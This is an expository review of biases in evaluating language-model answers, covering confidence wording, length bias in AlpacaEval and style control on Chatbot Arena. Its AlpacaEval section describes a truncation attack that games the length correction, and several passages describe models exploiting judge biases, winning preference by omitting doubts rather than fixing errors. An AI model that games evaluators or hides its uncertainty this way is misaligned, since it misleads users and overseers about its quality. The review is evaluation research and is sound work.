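A cleaner test would keep the answer the same and change only the expression of confidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that does this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, inserted a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I'm not sure" into answers to factual questions without altering anything else, and people corrected the results where necessary. Most of the experiments concern LLM judges, which often marked hedged answers wrong. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were worded neutrally and 73.7% when they were hedged.

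In a small comparison, the researchers had people judge 100 question-and-answer items. Separate groups of three raters judged the neutral, confident and hedged versions. Each rater saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the model was right. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both neutral and confident wording and 87.0% for hedged wording. The researchers conclude that people judge correctness and ignore markers of confidence and hedging.

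With 300 judgments in each group, the difference between 87.3% and 87.0% is a single judgment. But samples of that size could easily miss a difference of five points, and each of the three groups had different raters. More importantly, the test is weak for wrong answers, where Hosking and colleagues found the largest effect. Only about 15% of the benchmark's question-answering items are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 15 wrong answers, or 45 judgments per group. If confident wording had led raters to accept a few more wrong answers, overall accuracy would hardly have changed.

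Even so, the human result is very different from that of the crowdworkers who rated Hosking and colleagues' assertive answers, probably in large part because EMBER's raters could see the correct answer on the screen. In one example from EMBER's rating interface, the question is who wrote "It's Gonna Take a Lot of Love", and the correct answer is listed as Neil Young. The model's answer confidently names Randy Newman as a co-writer. A rater who has never heard the song can see the mismatch in seconds, and the words "I am confident" add no evidence.

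Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts themselves on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour. That works out at less than three minutes to read the prompt, which could be a whole news article, read two answers, and judge each for seven types of error. Looking up several facts in that time would be difficult, so the crowdworkers had reason to rely on tone instead.

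On this view, confident wording misleads raters more when answers are harder to check. Neither study tests this directly, since they differ in their tasks and texts as well as in how hard the answers are to check. A proper test would give all raters the same answers but only half of them the correct facts. Hosking and colleagues did find that crowdworkers who had checked for specific errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely, so having people check does change how they score an answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also lists time pressure as a common failure of annotation, because hurried raters may fall back on superficial features.

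This matters for RLHF because raters rarely have a reference answer. If every prompt had one, developers could reward correctness directly and would have less need for raters. Raters are most useful for open-ended requests, where checking is slow and the first impression has more influence.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied people who could barely check a language model's answers. They showed 301 participants questions with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions were either exam-style multiple choice, which most people without specialist knowledge find very hard, or trivia that participants were told not to look up. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned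 to possible answers.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The confidence of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 or 0.60, and these participants tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Most of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt did not reach readers through the explanations.

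In a second experiment, the researchers varied confidence and length separately. Each explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came in one of three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest contained only the answer and the statement of confidence, about nine words in all.

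Participants trusted "somewhat sure" answers less than "sure" ones, and "not sure" answers least. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Participants therefore showed a length bias even though length was not evidence of correctness. This suggests one reason why the raters whose preferences produced longer answers might have believed those answers were better.

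The study measures people's belief in a single answer, not their preference between two, so it bears only indirectly on RLHF. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions spread evenly across the models' confidence levels, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Blind trust therefore leads people to accept more wrong answers in this sample than it would on everyday questions.

The researchers used the same data to estimate what honest wording would achieve. They kept only the judgments in which the stated confidence matched the model's actual confidence, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer that the model gave a low probability. Participants' estimates were closer to the truth in these cases and had a higher AUC than with ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.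 They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The estimate comes from sorting existing responses, so it doesn't show how people would react over time to a model that hedged reliably.

### How well wording reflects certainty

Trusting confident wording would be reasonable if models sounded confident only when they had good grounds. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) compared how assertive a model sounds with how certain it is. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements from a fact-checking dataset were true, explain its verdict and score its uncertainty, and they adjusted that score to match its accuracy on separate examples. To measure assertiveness, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on texts that people had rated, which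 gave less than half the error of earlier methods.

GPT-4's explanations were somewhat more assertive when the model was more certain, but the correlation was only 0.3, so a reader could learn little about the model's certainty from its tone.

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked 467 Americans to rate the assertiveness of explanations from the same task. Their 1,868 ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (correlation 0.59), so the measure captures something that readers notice. In this set, the correlation between certainty and automatically scored assertiveness was only 0.05, but that figure exaggerates the problem because the researchers had rewritten each explanation to be more assertive and less assertive without regard to certainty, which would weaken any link. In the middle group, which appears to contain the original explanations, the correlation was 0.14. The result comes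 from one model and one kind of task, and a correlation can't show whether the wording is too bold on average.

More recently, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were classed as assertive, and the other 73.2% fell into a middle category, "qualified". Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong (64.0%) than answers without a hedge (40.2%), but hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56.

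*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that measuring a model's calibration is not enough to predict how much people will rely on it. An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that people do respond to hedges. When the researchers hedged only the turns where the model was wrong, participants accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%. When the model's own uncertainty determined the placement, 29 hedges fell on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones. Acceptance then fell by 16 points on the hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on correct turns overall, although neither drop was statistically significant. Misplaced hedges may therefore reduce people's trust in a model's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

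People may also do little to penalize an overconfident model. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested labels, percentages and other indicators of a chatbot's confidence. When the indicator didn't match the answer's accuracy, participants' trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Whether preference training makes answers more assertive

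If raters like assertive answers and miss their errors, RLHF should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues have two pieces of evidence for this, and neither is strong. The first is a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive crowdworkers found an answer and how highly other raters scored its quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity. As the researchers acknowledge, a correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raises the rating or good answers come across as assertive. This is harder to settle because the question asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and a clear, correct and well-argued answer is persuasive even if its tone is modest. The second piece of evidence, from the preambles, is somewhat better. Answers with an assertive preamble got slightly higher quality ratings than answers without a preamble, and answers with a cautious one got the lowest. But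 the cautious preamble also made many answers less useful.

The other evidence comes from comparing models. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B was more assertive than the other models, and Command 52B was the least assertive. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores without using reinforcement learning in the same way. The two models also differ in size, training data and developer, so any of these could explain the difference. The three researchers, two of whom worked at Cohere, Command's developer, call the result preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent base models. Command's results still show that a model can earn high ratings without sounding especially assertive.

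*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models trained with RLHF used more phrases that express certainty than phrases that express doubt, whereas base models and models trained only to follow instructions did the reverse. In human preference data, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the losing answers and 4.47% of the winning ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred answers with expressions of doubt 8% less often than answers with expressions of certainty, and 9% less often than plain statements. So raters penalized hedging but did not reward phrases like "I am certain". The scores of a reward model showed the same pattern more strongly.

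This makes assertiveness bias look somewhat different from how Hosking and colleagues describe it, because a model can benefit just by leaving out its doubts, without sounding emphatic. Part of the raters' dislike of hedging may also be justified. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong considerably more often than the rest, so in an individual comparison, a rater who knew nothing about the subject would do better to choose the answer without a hedge. Used as a training signal, however, this preference rewards a model for removing the hedge as much as for correcting the error, and removing the hedge is easier.

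## AlpacaEval before and after length control

Human ratings are too slow and expensive for comparing versions of a model every few days, so developers now use LLM judges for much of this work. AlpacaEval, one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, grew out of Stanford's work on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Its scores depended heavily on the length of the answers, and in 2024 its maintainers published a correction for length.

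### A fixed opponent and a fixed judge

AlpacaEval contains 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. The tested model and a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. For each instruction, it receives the two answers in random order and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches the baseline scores 50%.

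AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the responses but did not control for length or style, because they had found similar biases in human raters. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the judge's biases became a serious problem when AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, because models could then exploit them in ways that human raters would probably not reward.

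"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested how much length alone could change a score by adding one sentence to the prompt, which asked the model either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, slightly above the 23.6% of a standard GPT-4 on the March 2024 leaderboard.

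Researchers already knew that LLM judges could favor padded answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described a "repetitive list" attack. They took answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and inserted them before the originals, which doubled the list's length without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model usually judged the padded answer better, while GPT-4 rarely did.

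GPT-4's resistance to that attack makes the AlpacaEval result harder to interpret. A detailed answer may contain useful information that a concise one leaves out, so some of the 41-point gap between the two prompts may reflect a real difference in quality.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. OpenAI's researchers had asked the same question about Reddit summaries in 2020, and both groups used a logistic regression. For AlpacaEval it is

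log-odds that the judge prefers the model = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ

- θ is the model term, which measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, apart from length and the choice of instruction.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so that 0.5 becomes 0.46, 1 becomes 0.76 and 3 becomes 0.995. Each further stretch of text therefore counts for less.
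- φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Each model has its own φ, whereas OpenAI's formula had one length coefficient for all writers.
- γ measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, which might for instance be much better at coding than at other tasks. ψ measures how far the model's results follow that difficulty. These terms do not correct for anything but make the other estimates more precise.

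The researchers fit the regression to all models together to estimate γ for each instruction. They then keep γ fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, from its own 805 comparisons, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the others. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

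Suppose that on one instruction the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is 0. The log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, so the model has a 55% chance of winning and appears slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4, so at equal length its chance of winning would be only 40%. An answer two standard deviations longer than the baseline's would have a 59% chance of winning, and no answer, however long, could exceed 60%.

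The formula also keeps two properties of the ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if the model and the baseline swap roles, the win rates before and after the swap add up to 100%.

The correction creates a new way to cheat, however. A developer could submit complete answers only where the model clearly beats the baseline at about the same length, and cut all the others to a few characters. The model would lose nearly every comparison, but almost always with a very short answer, so the correction would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

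They therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the model term accounts for as many of the losses as possible. The penalty lowered the attack's score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw figure. Even without the penalty, this particular attack would not have helped a developer, because every GPT-4 version that the paper lists scored at least 30% after length control with its answers unaltered.

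### What the correction changed

The table shows the win rates of five models when asked for concise answers, given no special request and asked for detail.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | Ordinary, raw | Ordinary, controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
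| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. The other models changed much less. The gap went from 13.8 points to 12.2 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 5.4 to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalized standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but this figure doesn't show how much the effect varied between models. Part of the remaining gap may be justified, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something the user needs.

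Length control changed the order of the leaderboard considerably. In March 2024, a fine-tuned Mistral model that combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, at 29.0%. The Mistral model's answers averaged 2,616 characters, while those of Opus averaged 1,388. After length control, Opus scored 40.4% and the Mistral model 30.0%. The Mistral model fell eight places, as did two other open models with long answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places.

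Proprietary models generally rose in the ranking, while the models that fell the most were open ones trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias. Even if they had, their developers may not have intended it, because training on preferences tends to lengthen answers anyway. Some large changes in rank came from small changes in win rate. Guanaco 13B, one of the weakest models, dropped 12 places when its win rate went from 3.5% to 3.0%.

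The researchers tested the new ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this increase was 0.07, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two simpler corrections helped less. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference gave 0.96, and averaging the win rates on longer and shorter answers gave 0.95. The truncation attack also raised the averaged score by 40.8 points.

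Agreement with Arena is a weak test of length bias because, if Arena's voters favor longer answers, a judge with the same bias will agree with them well. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. The higher correlation after length control suggests that length influenced AlpacaEval's rankings more than Arena's, but it can't show how much influence length should have. Arena's operators have since developed their own adjustment for length and formatting.

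### When a longer answer contains more

The length-controlled win rate removes credit for useful extra content as well as for padding, as OpenAI's 2020 length correction for summaries does. Dubois and colleagues list among the win rate's limitations the assumption that users want to compare models at equal length.

The regression adds to this difficulty because it estimates φ by comparing the instructions on which a model wrote more than the baseline with those on which it wrote less. If the model writes at length mainly when it knows the subject well, its longer answers will win more often even with an unbiased judge, and the correction would then penalize the model for its knowledge.

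Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges favor longer answers mostly because they tend to contain more information. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its desirability and its "information mass". Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with an entropy formula.

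In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo answered the AlpacaEval instructions in different ways, and a judge compared these answers with its ordinary ones. The judge did not simply reward length. Copying the ordinary answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost, although their information mass was similar. Asking for thorough coverage of the relevant points raised the win rate to 65.8%.

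These tests rule out only the crudest kind of length bias. A judge can easily spot text repeated three times, but information mass and length are hard to separate in less extreme cases. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write answers in five length ranges, average entropy rose with each range, from 0.51 for the shortest answers to 0.63 for the longest. The win rate against the ordinary answers rose from 20.7% for answers under 200 words to 71.2% for those of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% for the longest.

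A more informative answer can also be the worse one. Hu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar problem in judges of answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on the original benchmark data, where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was the wrong choice half of the time, accuracy fell to just above chance.

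### Matching lengths instead of adjusting for them

Hu and colleagues' alternative to the regression, AdapAlpaca, changes the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers for every instruction, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge then compares the tested model's answer with the reference from the same range. This method requires no assumption about how length affects the judge, but asking a model to write to a given length may change the reference's quality.

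They also recruited 25 tech workers with expertise in language models to compare the same answers, with five people rating each part of the data. The table shows how often the answers in each row won, first against AlpacaEval's ordinary baseline and then against a reference of similar length. "Enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for a detailed, relevant and logical response.

| Answers | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, ordinary baseline | People, length-matched |
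|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1 | 25.7 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8 | 38.6 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 56.5 | 42.6 | 53.5 | 51.6 |

People reacted to detail about as strongly as the judge did, which supports the AlpacaEval designers' original reason for not controlling for length. However, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which LLM judges favored longer answers more than people did.

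Hu and colleagues compare length-controlled win rates with people's choices against the ordinary baseline. They find gaps of up to 24 points and conclude that length control is unreliable. But those choices include people's preference for longer answers, which the correction is supposed to remove. The length-matched column is a fairer comparison, and its gaps for GPT-4 Turbo are 6, 2 and 10 points instead of 24, 7 and 17.

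The correction still looks too generous to concise answers from other models. It gives Llama's concise answers 25.7%, while people chose them 7.2% of the time against references of similar length. The gap for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B is even larger, 31.0% against 8.6%. A likely reason is that when almost all of a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's, the regression has very few comparisons near equal length and has to extrapolate. The same problem would explain why GPT-4 Turbo's longest answers, of 800 to 1,000 words, scored 36.2% after length control, while those in the other four ranges scored between 43.8% and 54.3%.

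The length-matched references are also imperfect. The shortest range covers 0 to 200 words and its references average 146, so a 40-word reply would still be compared with a much longer one. On AdapAlpaca, the judge's win rates were within about 1.2 percentage points of the human raters' in all nine comparisons. That is very close agreement for 805 items, and the result needs repeating with other raters and judges.

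Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to measure how much of DPO's improvement comes from length. They tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which made the answers 39% to 45% longer. DPO raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, and the smallest model's by 4.7 and 3.2 points. Roughly two thirds to five sixths of the gain therefore remained when the compared answers had similar lengths. This is much more than in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, where length explained most of the rise in reward.

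### Newer judges

When Dubois and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges instead of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rates of five models changed, but their ranking did not. Newer judges, however, seem to differ in how they treat length.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, a short one and an expanded version meant to add words but no facts. An unbiased judge should call these a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one, so 0 means no overall preference.

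| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Same, with step-by-step reasoning | Same, with reasoning, rubric and swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With only 50 pairs, the largest scores are the only convincing ones. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 means it preferred the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be easily explained by chance. The "expanded" answer was also shorter than the original in 16 pairs, so the longer text was not always the one with added filler. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so none of the judges is current.

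In 25 other pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that did not prefer padding usually chose the longer answer when the extra text was useful.

The prompt mattered as much as the choice of model for some judges. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step moved its score from −0.04 to +0.26. None of the prompting strategies reduced length bias in all five judges, but the most elaborate one raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. A prompt can apparently make a judge agree more with people while also making it favor longer answers, perhaps partly because people favor them too.

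*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a much larger study, found almost no length bias in 21 judges tested on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench. The judges included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in early 2026. The highest correlation between the difference in length and a judge's verdict was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two judges that favored longer answers most in Soumik's test, had correlations of 0.001 and 0.003.

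The studies measure different things. Soumik's pairs were meant to contain the same information, so that only length could affect the choice. In MT-Bench, the answers also differ in quality, and a preference that decides between two equivalent answers may rarely matter when one is clearly better. But if longer answers tend to be better, as they were in the preference data that Singhal and colleagues used, even an unbiased judge should choose them somewhat more often. Correlations this close to zero in all 21 judges are therefore surprising, and the judges could have a preference for brevity that cancels out the real advantage of longer answers. Norman and colleagues suggest that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, but they warn against generalizing beyond their single prompt. They also switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering.

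Judges that assess images as well as text still seem vulnerable to length bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that they were more sensitive to wordiness than to answer order, and that some strongly preferred a wordier version with the same meaning.

Lukassen and colleagues' October 2026 experiment is better designed to separate a preference for length from a preference for brevity. They test seven LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each of 500 questions comes with two answers, both meant to be correct but one clearer. The researchers pad the less clear answer in one test and the clearer answer in another. A judge biased toward length will make more mistakes in the first test, and a judge biased toward brevity will make more in the second. They also send every original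 prompt twice, and count as bias only the changes in verdict beyond those that repetition alone produces. Across all their tests, which also cover cues such as fake citations and emotional tone, the typed decision models were more biased than the LLM judges of 2026.

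## Chatbot Arena votes and style control

On Chatbot Arena, the website whose rankings Dubois and colleagues used to check AlpacaEval, the public, not a language model, judges the answers. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023, and a company called Arena now runs it at arena.ai. Visitors tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers, so since 2024 the operators have also published a ranking that tries to remove the effects of length and formatting.

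### From blind votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers. Arena calls each contest a battle.

To rank the models, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which also links a reward model's scores to raters' choices. Here each score, or strength, belongs to a model instead of a single answer:

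log-odds that the left model wins = strength of left model − strength of right model

A logistic regression finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If visitors choose model A over model B 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.41, so A's strength is 0.41 higher than B's. If B leads model C by the same margin, the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if visitors have never compared the two.

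Arena displays the strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A difference of 0.41 in strength becomes 70 points, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Only the gaps between scores have meaning, so Arena has to fix one model's score. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in 2025 when the site was called LMArena, sets Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114.

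According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a filter for heavily repeated prompts, strengthened in July 2025, also removes about 10% of the votes. Another filter removes battles in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its name, which are less than 4% of the votes. The regression gives less weight to battles between models that appear often.

Scores near the top are often so close that their confidence intervals overlap. Arena has long treated such models as tied, so a small change in score can move a model several places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2026) reports that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change which model ranks first. When scores are this close, even a modest preference for length or formatting can substantially affect the rankings.

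### Adding style to the regression

By the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users considered much better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether length and formatting could explain the tie.

LMSYS counted four features of every answer: its length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It then added the difference in each feature to the regression:

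log-odds that the left model wins = strength of left model − strength of right model + Σ γ_k × z_k

z_k = normalize((left count − right count) / (left count + right count))

The coefficient γ_k measures how strongly visitors respond to feature k. The regression estimates these coefficients together with the models' strengths, so each strength estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS calls this adjustment style control.

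Dividing the length difference by the total length makes it relative. If the left answer has 600 tokens and the right one 300, the ratio is 300 / 900, or 0.33. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give the same ratio, but answers of 520 and 500 tokens, which also differ by 20, give only 0.02. AlpacaEval's length control uses the length difference itself, compressed by the tanh function.

The estimated coefficient for length is 0.249, but its effect on vote share depends on what "normalize" means, which LMSYS does not explain. If normalizing leaves the ratio unchanged, the 600-token answer gains 0.249 × 0.33 = 0.083 in log-odds, and an otherwise even battle becomes 52% to 48%, an advantage of 14 Elo points. But normalizing often means dividing by the standard deviation. With an illustrative standard deviation of 0.3, the 0.33 would become 1.1 and the longer answer's share would be 57%, an advantage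 of 48 Elo points. The second reading seems more likely because LMSYS compares the four coefficients with one another, which makes sense only if the features are on a common scale.

LMSYS also fitted the regression with only some of the features:

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
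| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant style factor and formatting is secondary. With all four features in the regression, the coefficient for length is eight times that for lists, the next largest. When length is left out, the coefficient for lists more than triples and the one for bold text nearly triples. Long answers usually contain more lists and bold text, so omitting length causes part of its effect to be counted as an effect of formatting. Because of this overlap, it is somewhat uncertain how much each feature contributes even when all four are included.

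### Which models rose and fell

The table shows the ranks of seven models before and after the adjustment. "Hard prompts" are a separate category of more demanding requests.

| Model | Overall, no control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, no control | Hard prompts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
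| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth overall and tied for first on hard prompts. LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, also rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus rose more, from 16th to 10th overall and from 14th to 7th on hard prompts.

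Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone, so it probably lost votes because its answers were lightly formatted rather than short. A model's adjustment depends on the style feature's coefficient and on how much the model's answers differ from its rivals' in that feature. Length can therefore have the largest effect on the average vote while formatting matters more for a particular model.

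Style control fits one coefficient per feature for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model. A shared coefficient is harder to manipulate, since a developer can't change it much by submitting unusually short answers.

The top of the ranking hardly changed. The OpenAI model stayed first under every version of the adjustment, so style alone cannot explain its lead.

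### Tone and emojis

The models on Arena were becoming noticeably more cheerful by early 2025, and the site's operators extended the regression to measure whether this won votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer. They instructed Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, based only on how the chatbot expressed itself and not on the user's messages or the subject of the conversation.

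| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Markdown headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Markdown lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Markdown bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

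Markdown is the simple markup that models use to write headers, lists and bold text. Length is again by far the largest factor, with a coefficient close to its 2024 value of 0.249. Visitors rewarded a positive tone and penalized a neutral or negative one. The coefficients for positive answers shrink by a third or more once the regression includes length and formatting, so positive answers were probably also longer or more heavily formatted.

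The number of emojis made almost no difference, with a slightly negative coefficient. Emojis may still influence voters. Gemini very likely treats them as a sign of a cheerful tone, in which case the tone categories already contain most of their effect.

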